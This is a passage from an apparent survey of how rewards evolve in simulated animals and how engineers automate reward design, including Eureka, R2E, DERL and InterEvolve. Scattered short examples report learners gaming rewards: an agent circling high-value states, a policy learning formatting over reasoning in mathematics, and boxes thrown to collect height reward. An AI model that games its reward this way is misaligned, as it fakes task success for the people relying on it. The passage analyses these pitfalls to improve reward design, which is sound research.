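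Robson's argument explains why animals have goals, but not why food would be a goal in its own right. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, point to one reason in Robson's own approach. An agent that cared only about descendants would have too small a sample to learn from. Suppose a better diet raised the chance of a birth in a given year from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an animal would need about 290 years on each diet. An animal with a taste for certain nutrients gets feedback at every meal.

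Samuelson and Swinkels' own explanation is that animals misjudge their chances. In their model, an agent decides once whether to accept an option, such as eating. It succeeds, meaning that it survives to reproduce, with probability $p$ if it eats and $q$ if it doesn't. It gets only a rough impression of each probability. Success has a utility of 1, and eating has a utility of $y$ whatever happens afterwards. If $\delta$ is the agent's estimate of $p - q$, it eats when $y + \delta > 0$. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best $y$ for selection satisfies

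$$\mathbb{E}\{\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,\} = 0$$

The agent is undecided when $\delta = -y$, so the condition requires that eating and not eating are actually equally good on average in those cases. If the agent's estimates are right there, $y$ should be zero, and the agent needs no liking for food.

In one of their examples, $p$ varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent perceives it exactly. The true $q$ is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. With $y = 0$, the agent is undecided when $p$ equals this random number. On average $p$ is then 1/2, so eating would be better by 1/6. With a taste for eating, the agent is undecided at lower values of $p$, which average $(1-y)/2$. This average equals the true $q$ when $y = 1/3$. The agent's chance of success then rises from 50% to 52.5%, compared with 55.6% for an agent that knew the true $q$. The taste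 therefore makes up for a little under half of what the agent loses by not knowing $q$.

The best utility for an action therefore depends on how the agent misjudges it and has little to do with the action's average value. If an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, it needs no separate liking for courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels explain fears in a similar way. Crossing a swamp might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and otherwise be uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom might kill 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and make the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier per try, but people who survive it don't eat it again. Someone who crosses the swamp daily gets no warning and has about a 31% chance of dying within a year. Fear of snakes is more useful than fear of the mushroom because people can't learn from experience to avoid snakes.

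The result depends on the strong assumption that the agent turns all its impressions into estimates by a single rule. In the example, an agent with a separate rule for not eating could ignore the useless impression, assume 1/3 every time and reach 55.6% with no taste for food. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any animal's reasoning is coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. They also argue that selection can change a taste far more easily than it can build in knowledge. Liking carrots a little more takes a small mutation, whereas a summary of what people now know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages. This is plausible, but they support it with comparisons rather than measurements.

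The theory is also better at explaining why tastes exist than at predicting which ones evolve. The best $y$ depends on fine details of what the agent knows. In most of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples, better information goes with a weaker taste, but in one it goes with a stronger taste. A theorist with enough freedom to choose assumptions about what ancestral humans knew could probably explain almost any taste after the fact.

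Rayo and Robson reach a similar conclusion without assuming that individuals reason badly. Evolutionary history has established that fatty food is good for survival, which no individual could easily find out, but only the individual knows where food is today. If individuals knew both facts, a utility that depended only on offspring would be enough. Since they don't, Rayo and Robson add a term to the utility for the action itself, and under their assumptions the individual then makes the best choice that the combined information allows. This individual would give up some expected offspring for more food, but would still have more offspring on average than one who cared only about offspring.

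### A reward for one learner

In both literatures, the best reward depends on both the goal and the learner. The corridor agent that plans two steps ahead needs a bonus for visiting new cells, while the one that plans five steps ahead doesn't, although both are after the same food. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of reward functions changed with the learning algorithm, as we would expect if the best reward depends on the learner.

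Reinforcement learning textbooks advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by hand, because people are bad at guessing which hints will help. Their own rewards contain a good deal of "how", but they found these rewards by testing thousands of candidates on the learner that would use them. This brute-force search is practical only in tiny worlds. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead improves the agent's reward in small steps during the agent's lifetime.

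A reward that suits a weak learner may also be wrong for a strong one. Sorg and colleagues' last experiment used the acrobot, a hanging arm with two links that an agent has to swing until the tip rises above a line. The usual reward is −1 for every step until it succeeds. The best reward they found was about $h - 0.1$, where $h$ is the height of the tip, which runs from −1 to 1 with the line at 0.5. It shortened learning except when the agent's value estimates were at their coarsest setting. But an agent skilled enough to hold the tip at 0.4 would earn 0.3 on every step it stayed there and have no reason to cross the line. The learner in the experiment wasn't that skilled, so the reward worked. A designer who later switched to a better learner would have to search for a reward again.

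## What happens when rewards evolve and behaviour is learned?

Singh, Sorg and their colleagues searched for rewards by testing candidates on simulated learners and keeping the best. In nature, rewards evolve within a population as its members learn, breed and die. Researchers have simulated this process since the 1980s, at first to find out whether learning affects evolution.

### How learning guides evolution

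*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed that learning can influence evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene makes its connection present (1), absent (0) or controlled by a switch that the organism sets during its life (?). Only one of the 1,048,576 possible networks gives any advantage, so a network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none. The organism learns by trying random switch settings, and it stops if it finds the good network.

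Without switches, evolution can only guess. With them, an organism that has inherited part of the solution has some chance of learning the rest. Suppose that it can make 1,000 tries in its life and that all its fixed genes are correct:

| Connections left to learning | Chance of success per try | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% |
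| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | Almost 100% |

Selection can therefore favour organisms with more correct genes before any of them has inherited the whole solution. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) says that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Biologists call this effect the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

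In the simulation, the population found the good network after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Evolution without learning never found it, and would have lost it again after finding it by chance. If an organism with 20 correct genes mates with an ordinary one, their offspring inherit a mixture, and one wrong gene ruins the network. On average, such an organism had less than one equally good child without learning and more than one with learning. But Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme problem, and they accept that the effect matters little if small genetic improvements usually bring small gains in fitness, because evolution can then make progress without learning.

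Learning can also hide genetic shortcomings from selection. An organism with three connections left to learn needs only eight tries on average, so it does almost as well as one born with the whole solution. Hinton and Nowlan found very little selection for setting the last few connections genetically.

The organisms in this model have to recognise the good network when they find it, and Hinton and Nowlan assumed that they could. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that this means the experimenter did the evaluating. An animal might learn some of its standards of success, but it would need another standard to guide that learning, so at least one has to be innate.

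### An inherited evaluation network

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes simulated agents whose standard of success evolves. They live in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a number for how good its situation is, and its inherited weights stay fixed during the agent's life. The action network chooses the agent's moves, and its inherited weights change as the agent learns. If the evaluation has risen since the previous step, the learning algorithm makes the agent's last action more likely in that situation, and if it has fallen, less likely.

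Suppose an evaluation network multiplies the nearness of a carnivore by −2, and nearness is 0.5 at four squares away and 1 on an adjacent square. When a carnivore moves from four squares away to an adjacent square, the evaluation drops from −1 to −2. The agent's reward is this change, so it becomes less likely to repeat the moves that let the carnivore approach. Potential-based shaping also rewards changes in a potential, but it adds them to another reward. Here there is no other reward, so the inherited potential defines the agent's whole goal.

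The same arrangement can hide bad instincts from selection. An agent might inherit an action network that walks towards carnivores and an evaluation network that gives a low score when they get closer. If the agent unlearns the habit before a carnivore reaches it, it survives about as well as an agent with better instincts, so selection does little to remove the habit from the population.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They gave no statistical tests and left out many of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent. A trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps:

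| Agents | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Evolution and learning together did best again, but evolution added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved, and evolution alone did slightly worse than walking at random. Selection had never improved the evaluation networks of the agents that only learned, so these results are weak evidence that useful goals evolved. The researchers limited runs to 2,000 steps because of their hardware, which may have given evolution too little time. They also had to fill in settings missing from the original. When they replaced both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations lasted about 200 steps longer,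 so changing the encoding helped more than three times as much as adding evolution to learning.

Batali and Grundy raise a different doubt about the original experiment. Its evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. These quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced, so evolution had little to discover beyond "more is better". In their own simulations, no input was an obvious sign of fitness. One of their worlds has 16 states, each written as four binary digits, and each of the four actions flips one digit. A state with two 1s adds a point of fitness, a state with three or four 1s takes one away, and the others change nothing. The agents evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to raise their fitness in some worlds but not in others. The successful evaluations misrepresented the world systematically, often in ways that improved behaviour.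 This fits the finding that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from fitness.

### Foragers that inherit a taste for food

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, dropped the fitness score, so no program ranks their foragers. The foragers move around a flat world in which every item of food gives one unit of energy. Staying alive and moving both use energy. Foragers with more energy are more likely to have a child, and those that are old or low on energy are more likely to die.

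A forager's reward at each step is

$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$$

where $n$ is the number of items it has just eaten and $|a|$ is how hard it is pushing itself along. A child inherits both weights with small random changes, along with 40% of its parent's energy. It doesn't inherit the parent's policy, so every newborn starts with a random neural network and learns by reinforcement.

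Each run began with 50 foragers whose weights were close to zero. The population settled at about 130 to 150, and the run continued for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs, almost every forager in the late population had a positive weight for food, usually above 4. Mutation alone scatters the weights in all directions, so selection must have produced this preference for food.

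The weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs, which makes sense because moving uses energy. In the other two it became strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a liking for movement helps newborns, who have to find their first food by chance before they can learn to look for it. The same liking makes an experienced forager waste energy. Because an inherited weight is fixed for life, it has to suit both ages, so Kanagawa and Doya suggest letting rewards change as a forager grows up.

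They then changed the size of the world and the position of the food:

| World | Mean lifetime (steps) | Food eaten per step | Evolved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 0.0010 | Food strongly positive, movement strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Larger, so food is sparser | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Similar, with movement somewhat lower |
| Smaller, so food is denser | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Food slightly positive, no clear pattern for movement |
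| Food concentrated in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no change from the start |
| Food moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Food positive, movement mostly negative |

Where food was easy to find, foragers survived whether or not they found it rewarding, so there was little selection on their rewards. A population can therefore do very well in one world and still inherit rewards that would be inadequate in a harsher one.

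Other runs added a second kind of food. Poor food gave 0.2 units of energy, yet its reward weight ended up anywhere from negative to positive. Poisonous food took energy away (Kanagawa and Doya give the loss as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another), and its weight still became positive in most runs. The environment could hold up to 120 items of normal food and 40 of poison. A forager that ate both in that proportion would still gain at least 0.6 units per item, so it could survive the mistake of seeking out poison. Selection reliably set only the reward that mattered most, and the others drifted.

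### Fear, company and pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators. A predator that catches a prey animal gains 60% of the prey's energy. Both species inherit four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, and learn their behaviour from scratch. Each run started with 150 prey and 10 predators, with populations capped at 450 and 50. Runs lasted 10.24 million steps, long enough for about 500 generations of prey but only about 50 of predators.

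In this model, fear is a negative weight for seeing a predator. The weight's effect on the reward grows as the predator gets closer, and a weight of −20 subtracts 2 points per step from the prey's reward when a predator is within touching distance. Fear often evolved, but in two of the five runs most prey evolved a positive weight for seeing predators, together with a strongly positive weight for seeing other prey.

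In another run, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. One had mostly positive weights for seeing predators and lived in larger groups. The other had negative weights for both predators and prey, spent more time alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lineages lived side by side, and the second, fearful one became the larger between eight and nine million steps.

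When predators had wider mouths, which made prey easier to catch, the prey evolved stronger fear and found company more rewarding. In the world with the most food, most prey evolved positive reward weights for seeing predators.

Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with pitfalls that never moved. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, a serious loss, but some agents survived three or four falls. Two of seven runs ended in extinction. In the other five, the weight for seeing a pitfall became positive. Food had collected around the pitfalls, so agents that approached them found more to eat, but many of them died there.

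Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear depends on predators that hunt, kill and multiply. But the pitfalls differed from predators in all of these ways and also had food around them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The reward may have contributed too, because it had no term for losing energy, so a fall was not in itself unpleasant for the agent. An agent with an inherited dislike of injury might have learned to reach the food without falling in, but no mutation could produce that dislike.

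### Rewards for the good of the group

When predators had the widest mouths, their reward weight for eating often became negative. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint kept them from wiping out their prey. The problem with this explanation is that a restrained predator leaves prey for its greedier rivals, which then have more offspring.

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of conflict in two five-player games. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear away waste, which earns nothing. Suppose a spell of cleaning produces 10 more apples, which the players share equally, and the cleaner misses 3 apples it could have picked meanwhile. The group gains 7 apples, but the cleaner loses 1 while each of the others gains 2. In *Harvest*, apples grow back only where other apples are left nearby,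 so players destroy the supply if they pick too quickly.

Each player's reward is its own score plus an inherited reward, which a tiny neural network computes from what all five players have recently earned. Players learn quickly under a fixed reward network, which evolves much more slowly. Wang and colleagues kept a population of 50 agents and drew five at a time to play. Without the inherited reward, groups ended with a total of 0 in *Cleanup* and about 400 in *Harvest*. Giving each agent its own reward network and selecting agents by their individual scores did no better in *Cleanup* and only moderately better in *Harvest*, because the networks evolved to reward selfish behaviour.

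The solution was to evolve the reward networks separately. In each game, all five players received the same reward network but had different policies. Selection copied the policies according to each player's own score, and the reward networks according to the group's total score. These groups did as well as groups with a hand-written dislike of inequality. In *Cleanup*, it was enough for players to find other players' rewards rewarding. In *Harvest*, the evolved network combined two terms with opposite signs, which may have discouraged players from picking too much.

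The researchers chose to judge reward networks by the group's total score, though they wrote no reward for cooperation itself. Individual reward networks also worked if cooperative agents played only with each other, but the researchers then had to write a measure of cooperativeness, such as the number of steps an agent spent cleaning. The agents had perfect knowledge of one another's scores, which animals and robots rarely have. Copied agents kept their learned policies, so this evolution was partly Lamarckian.

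### Learning that stops using reward

In all these simulations, evolution changes the reward that the agent learns from. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) also lets evolution change how agents learn. An agent has ten steps to reach a target one unit away, and at the end it receives a reward of 1 minus the remaining distance. The task is hard because the agent's view of the target has been rotated by an angle it doesn't know. The angle stays the same for 50 attempts and then changes, so no inherited rule for turning what the agent sees into movement could work every time.

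An agent can learn the angle from rewards by trial and error, but it does better to watch how the target appears to move, which takes only one step and no reward. If the agent moves east, the target should appear to shift west. If the target appears to shift north instead, the agent can tell how far its view has been turned.

Arnold and colleagues gave their agents two ways to learn. One was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other was a set of evolved connections that adjusted the rest of the network in response to what the agent saw and did, without access to the reward. They evolved 100 agents for 1,500 generations. Learning from reward appeared by generation 3, and the evolved connections began to help it by generation 5. From about generation 10, the connections could produce useful learning by themselves, and by the end of the run, updates from reward had fallen to zero.

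The final agent scored over 0.9 within 5 attempts and stopped improving after 10, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needed more than 3,000 attempts. But learning from reward had been essential to evolving the agent. When Arnold and colleagues left it out from the start, evolution made no progress in 1,500 generations. The agent's evolution resembles the Baldwin effect, except that a method of learning became innate rather than a behaviour.

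Achieving this speed took 480 million attempts, with 100 agents each making 50 attempts at each of 64 versions of the task for 1,500 generations. About half of the mutations that changed connection weights weren't purely random, because they used the results of the parent's own learning, which biological mutation doesn't do. The reward still determined which agents reproduced, so the researchers had to specify it just as carefully as before.

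### What to inherit and what to learn

The foragers inherited a taste for food and learned where to find it, which is the split that Singh and colleagues expected between the reward function and the value function. Rats show a similar split. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s that Arnold and colleagues recount, rats that fell ill after drinking learned to connect the illness with the flavour of the drink, even after a long delay, but not with lights or sounds that had come at the same time. Illness tends to come from something swallowed for every rat, but which flavour to avoid depends on where the rat lives.

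Agents can learn a feature for a while even if it is the same in every life, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where the good network never changed. Learning helped evolution find that network, and part of it could then be inherited instead of learned. If a feature is unpredictable, agents have to keep learning it.

The division stops working when something that the reward treats as constant changes. If the foragers' food became poisonous, newborns would keep learning to seek it until selection changed the inherited weight. With the mutations in Kanagawa and Doya's first simulation, a weight of 4 would become negative in only about one birth in 630. Even if the descendants of a child with a negative weight doubled in number every generation, they would need about seven generations to fill a population of 140. If the food switched between nourishing and poisonous every two or three generations,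 the inherited taste would usually be out of date.

Something like this may have happened to the wide-mouthed predators in one of the runs in Kanagawa and Doya's later study. Just before they died out, they had high reward weights for eating and for seeing prey. These weights are useful while prey are plentiful, but the number of prey suddenly collapsed, and the predators were extinct soon after two million steps, or about ten predator generations at the usual pace. Even in ordinary runs, the two populations rose and fell in cycles of about a million steps. That is some 50 generations for the prey but only 5 for the predators, so slow breeders like the predators have much less chance to adjust their rewards before conditions reverse.

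One remedy is to reward something that stays useful through the change. A forager rewarded for gaining energy, whatever it ate, could learn to avoid the food while it was poisonous and return to it later. Another remedy is for parents to adjust the rewards they pass on based on their own experience.

### What the researchers still chose

Kanagawa and Doya limited the foragers' reward to food and movement, and evolution set their weights. The foragers therefore could not evolve a reward for energy. Kanagawa and Doya also chose how fast and how far the weights could change. In the predator study, typical mutations were about 20 times as large as in the first foraging study, and the weights could range from −100 to 100 instead of −10 to 10.

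The agents' energy use needed the most careful tuning. In the foraging world, no population died out in ten trial runs with the settings Kanagawa and Doya chose. When they doubled the energy needed to stay alive, 90% of the runs ended in extinction, and when they doubled the energy needed to move, all of them did. But when life was too easy, as in the small world, rewards hardly evolved. Kanagawa and Doya therefore had to find the narrow range of difficulty in which the experiment worked by trial and error, much as other designers adjust a reward function. The predator world was even more delicate. At the highest rate of food growth, extinctions were so common that they could use only 5 of 13 runs, and the rewards they report for that world come from the minority of populations that survived.

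## Can engineers automate the search for a reward function?

Kanagawa and Doya let rewards evolve without a task in mind. An engineer usually has a task, and can use the outer loop to find a reward function under which an agent learns that task well. A program proposes a reward function, trains an agent with it, and scores the agent on the engineer's outer metric, such as how often a robot opens a drawer. The program then uses the score to choose which reward functions to propose next.

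Each trial usually takes a full training run, so it matters how much information the program gets from each one. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively, without using the results from one candidate to choose the next, so they needed thousands of candidates even in tiny worlds.

### Evolving reward programs

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which evolves short computer programs. He chose an existing system, PushGP, which runs programs that put values on a stack and combine the ones at the top. In simplified form, a reward program for the food-and-water grid might be:

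```
hungry -0.1 *   thirsty -0.3 *   +
```

This program multiplies hunger (1 or 0) by −0.1 and thirst by −0.3 and adds the results, so an agent that is both hungry and thirsty gets −0.4. A mutation might change −0.3 to −0.27 or replace the plus sign, and crossover joins part of one program to part of another. Programs whose agents score well on the outer metric produce more offspring. Here the metric was the number of steps the agent spent without hunger, across worlds with food and water in different corners.

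With hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved reward function beat the best one from the exhaustive search. Niekum attributes this to the exhaustive search trying only a fixed set of values, while evolution could also find values in between. Adding the agent's coordinates as inputs slowed progress for about ten generations and then gave a slightly better reward function. Niekum also added up to four inputs that were random whole numbers from 0 to 4, and the evolved reward functions soon stopped using them. An exhaustive search over a table of rewards would need entries for all 625 combinations of four such inputs. These were early results in a deliberately small world. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) covers the method at greater length.

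### Tracing the metric back to the reward

Evolution uses only the final score of each agent. An engineer who knows the equations of the learning algorithm can instead calculate how a small change in the reward would change the score. Suppose a forager has to choose between a bush and a pond, and the outer metric $\rho$ is the probability that it chooses the bush. The forager first tries each once. Its value estimates start at zero and its learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, so a reward of $r$ for the bush gives an estimate of $Q = 0.1\,r$. The forager then chooses the bush with probability

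$$\rho = \frac{e^{Q/\tau}}{e^{Q/\tau} + e^{Q_{\text{pond}}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, here 0.1, sets how much randomness remains in the choice. If both rewards are zero, $\rho$ is 0.5. The chain rule gives the effect of the bush's reward on the metric:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dr} = \frac{d\rho}{dQ}\cdot\frac{dQ}{dr} = \frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{\tau}\cdot\alpha = 2.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

Raising the bush's reward by 0.1 therefore raises the probability by about 0.025. A program can raise the reward slightly, train the forager again and repeat.

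In a longer life, each estimate also affects later estimates, later choices and the states that the agent gets to see. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, account for this by working backwards from the last step of a life to the first:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial R(s,a,s')} = \sum_{t} \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial Q_t(s,a)}\cdot\frac{\partial Q_t(s,a)}{\partial R(s,a,s')}$$

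Here $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for going from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, and $Q_t(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate for that action at time $t$. The first factor on the right includes everything the estimate later influences.

On the food-and-water grid, Dabney and Barto started from random rewards. After a little over 100 simulated lives, they had a reward almost as good as the best one from the exhaustive search, and the calculation took minutes. The method needs a fitness function whose equation is known and differentiable. It also has no gradient to follow when an agent earns no fitness in its whole life. When that happened, Dabney and Barto changed the rewards slightly at random.

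Dabney and Barto also tried using the optimal value function as the reward, since it measures how promising each state is. In a three-room grid with one goal, this did no better than random negative rewards. The agent kept circling through states with positive values because it could collect reward without reaching the goal. The experts in the study by Booth and colleagues made much the same mistake when they set rewards by how good each situation was. Rewarding changes in value, as potential-based shaping does, worked well on the same grid, but getting the values required solving the task first.

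Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adapted the idea to agents that adjust the parameters of their policy directly, and applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\eta$ for those of the learned reward, one training update turns $\theta$ into $\theta'$, and

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \frac{dJ}{d\theta'}\cdot\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

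where $J$ is the total of the task's original reward. The agent trains on the learned and original rewards added together, but only the original one serves as the outer metric. The engineer therefore still has to write a reward for the task, and the learned part makes it easier to learn from.

### Evolving the loss as well

A learning algorithm usually converts rewards into a loss, a number that training lowers by adjusting the policy's parameters. In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), OpenAI evolved the loss as a neural network that takes in the agent's recent experience. The outer loop adjusts this network so that agents trained with it earn more total reward on the task. The evolved loss replaces both the reward the agent learns from and much of the learning algorithm.

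OpenAI evolved a loss for training simulated four-legged "ants" to walk to targets in the right half of an arena. New ants trained with the same loss also learned to walk to a target on the left. Ants trained with a rival method, which learns an adaptable policy directly, kept going to the right. However, OpenAI expected the evolved loss to be useless for a very different task such as the video game *Space Invaders*, whereas a standard loss works for both.

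*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* reviews other systems, which learn the update rule of a reinforcement learning algorithm. A better update rule helps an agent learn from whatever rewards it receives, but somebody still has to provide the rewards.

### Language models that write reward code

A language model trained on a great deal of code and text about robots can start the search much closer to a usable reward than a random program can. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward functions from a description of the task and the variables in the simulator. The system trained an agent with each, and GPT-4 revised the best reward using data from that reward's training run. The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on every task in one robotics benchmark and on 15 of 20 tasks for robot hands. Most of the rewards that beat the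 human ones correlated only weakly with them.

Three years later, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran this method in *R2E* and found a weakness. The method revises only the best reward from the latest round, so it loses a good reward if the next round goes badly. R2E keeps the five best rewards found so far. It also gives the language model different instructions for different proposals. Some must combine two good rewards, some must depart from the current best, and some must only make the current best more stable. Each search runs for five rounds of 16 rewards, with more of the proposals that depart from the current best early on and none in the last round.

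In one task, two robot hands must lift a pot by its handles. No agent succeeded with the first-round rewards. Chang and colleagues print an example that gave 0.5 points per step for a pot that wasn't moving, even if it was on the table. Lifting the pot at half a metre per second would cut this to about 0.18. Raising it 10 centimetres from half a metre below the goal would add only about 0.02 for getting closer, so an agent that started to lift would at first lose reward. A later proposal rewarded stillness only near the goal and added a bonus for upward movement.

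The final reward has the same fault as the naive progress bonus for the cyclist, because it rewards moving the pot up and deducts nothing for moving it down. But the bonus for raising the pot is at most 0.84 per step, while holding it still at the goal earns about 2.9 from two other terms, so the agent has no incentive to bob it up and down. An engineer can check this by reading the code, which is an advantage over a neural-network reward model.

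R2E beat its rivals on all 14 tasks. For six of them, Chang and colleagues give scores on a scale where 0 is the result from rewarding success alone and 1 is the result from the reward written by the benchmark's designers. R2E averaged 2.49 and *Eureka*'s method 1.46 with the same language model. But one task, opening a cabinet drawer, accounts for much of R2E's lead. The designers' reward did very badly there, so R2E scored about 8. On the other five tasks, R2E averaged 1.36 and *Eureka*'s method 1.13. The search also picked the best of 80 rewards using the same metric as the scores. The designers may have tried many versions too, but not necessarily with that metric in mind.

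On four graphics cards, a complete search took from 46 minutes for a simulated drone to about 12 hours for the hardest hand tasks. Even for a task that used 210,000 tokens, the units in which providers bill for text, the language model would have cost less than 1.5 yuan.

### Training the model that proposes rewards

The language model in R2E gets better examples each round but isn't trained. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* presents DERL, which trains the language model that writes its reward formulas. This small model writes eight formulas per round, and each serves as the reward for training a second model, the policy. The share of validation tasks that the trained policy solves becomes the reward for training the first model, so both models are trained by reinforcement learning.

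The formulas combine a few hand-written components. For household tasks in a text-based world, $g_1$ is 1 if the agent completes the task, and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are average scores for its reasoning steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One formula from the search was

$$g_1 + \frac{g_2\,g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

A successful attempt with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 earns $1 + 0.25 - 0 = 1.25$. For mathematics, the components are a correct answer, an answer in the required format, markers such as "Step 1", and the correct answer appearing anywhere in the text. A model could often satisfy the last one by listing many numbers, so the weights matter. The rewards led to these success rates:

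| Reward for training | Household tasks of types not seen in training | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Success or correct answer only | 29.7% | 59.1% |
| Plain average of the components | 30.5% | 54.9% |
| Hand-designed reward for reasoning steps | 56.3% | Not tested |
| Formula found by DERL | 65.0% | 60.5% |

The plain average made the mathematics results worse, apparently because the policy learned good formatting at the expense of good reasoning. DERL avoided this, but its gain over rewarding only correct answers was small. On easier school problems, it reached 79.2%, compared with 77.2% when GPT-4o proposed the formulas without further training, 76.5% for random search and 75.8% for rewarding only correct answers. DERL trained 56 policies to find the formula that gave this 3.4-point gain over the simplest reward.

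The standard search takes 40 to 128 runs. Another version, which switches to a new formula at each stage of training, solved 76.4% of the unfamiliar household tasks, and its search used only as much computation as eight ordinary training runs. This fits the finding that the best reward depends on the learner, because the policy is a more capable learner late in training than at the start.

### Trying out rewards without retraining

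Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *InterEvolve*, avoid a training run for each candidate reward by training a single controller for a simulated humanoid robot in advance. This controller can carry out behaviour for many different rewards. To try a new reward, the system scores about 50,000 stored situations with that reward and condenses the scores into a list of numbers that steers the controller. Each candidate then takes a few hundred simulated attempts.

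A language model writes the reward in up to three stages, for example carrying a box to a table and then letting go. Each stage has its own reward and a condition for moving on to the next. A numerical optimiser tunes the weights, and the language model revises the stages after receiving a report of which requirements the robot failed and where. Averaged over eight kinds of task, such as tipping a box over, pushing it through a gate or kicking it to a mark, the results were:

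| Reward program | Success rate | Graphics-card hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 8.0% | None |
| Written by a person, weights tuned | 18.0% | 0.6 |
| Language model's first attempt, weights tuned | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| Revised over five rounds | 86.5% | 2.1 |

Most designers revise a program after watching it fail, but nobody revised the human-written programs here. The table is therefore better evidence that revision helps than that language models design rewards better than people do. The method is also limited to what the controller has already learned. Kicking was rare in the controller's training data, and only 59.4% of attempts to kick a box to a mark succeeded.

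### When is a metric easier to write than a reward?

All of these systems rank rewards by an outer metric, so the engineer has to specify that metric instead of the reward. This helps when success is easy to recognise but hard to learn from. The outer metric can be a plain yes or no at the end of an attempt, because it doesn't have to help an untrained agent find its first success. It can also use measurements that the agent never sees. For example, an engineer can easily write a check that a pen's cap has come off, but a reward that guides two robot hands towards pulling it off needs many terms and weights.

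The metric also filters out rewards that agents can game. A cyclist trained on the naive progress bonus would never arrive, so a search that counted arrivals would discard the bonus. Xu and colleagues report a similar case, in which their language model can read lessons from earlier tasks. One lesson is to reward the height of a box only while a hand is touching it, because height alone favours a box flying through the air. When DERL's developers deliberately reversed the sign of the formatting component, the formula writer corrected for this by learning to give the component a negative weight.

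No such filter catches mistakes in the metric, so somebody has to anticipate them. When the robot must put a box down, the criteria include a final distance of more than 0.35 metres between hand and box. Xu and colleagues explain that no other measurement would distinguish a robot that had let go from one that had frozen at the target with the box still in its hands. Partial credit also needs care, because a robot that stood still met 49.1% of the criteria on average. Many of them only require it to stay upright or avoid doing something. InterEvolve can use a language model to turn a written request into criteria. The criteria then stay fixed so that the model writing the rewards can't make the task easier, but the user still has to trust that the criteria express the request.

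A metric that is too strict recreates the bootstrap problem in the outer loop. In the first round of the pot task, for example, every candidate scored zero. R2E got past this because its language model could generate a plausible new candidate from the failed code, whereas genetic programming would have had to find a better one by chance.

For some goals, the metric is no easier to write than the reward. If the owner of a household robot can't say how many points to deduct for a scuffed wall, moving the deduction into an outer metric doesn't help. Engineers can instead ask people to judge the trained agents. Chang and colleagues mention an earlier system, REvolve, that did this, although they used automatic feedback instead of people in their own comparison.

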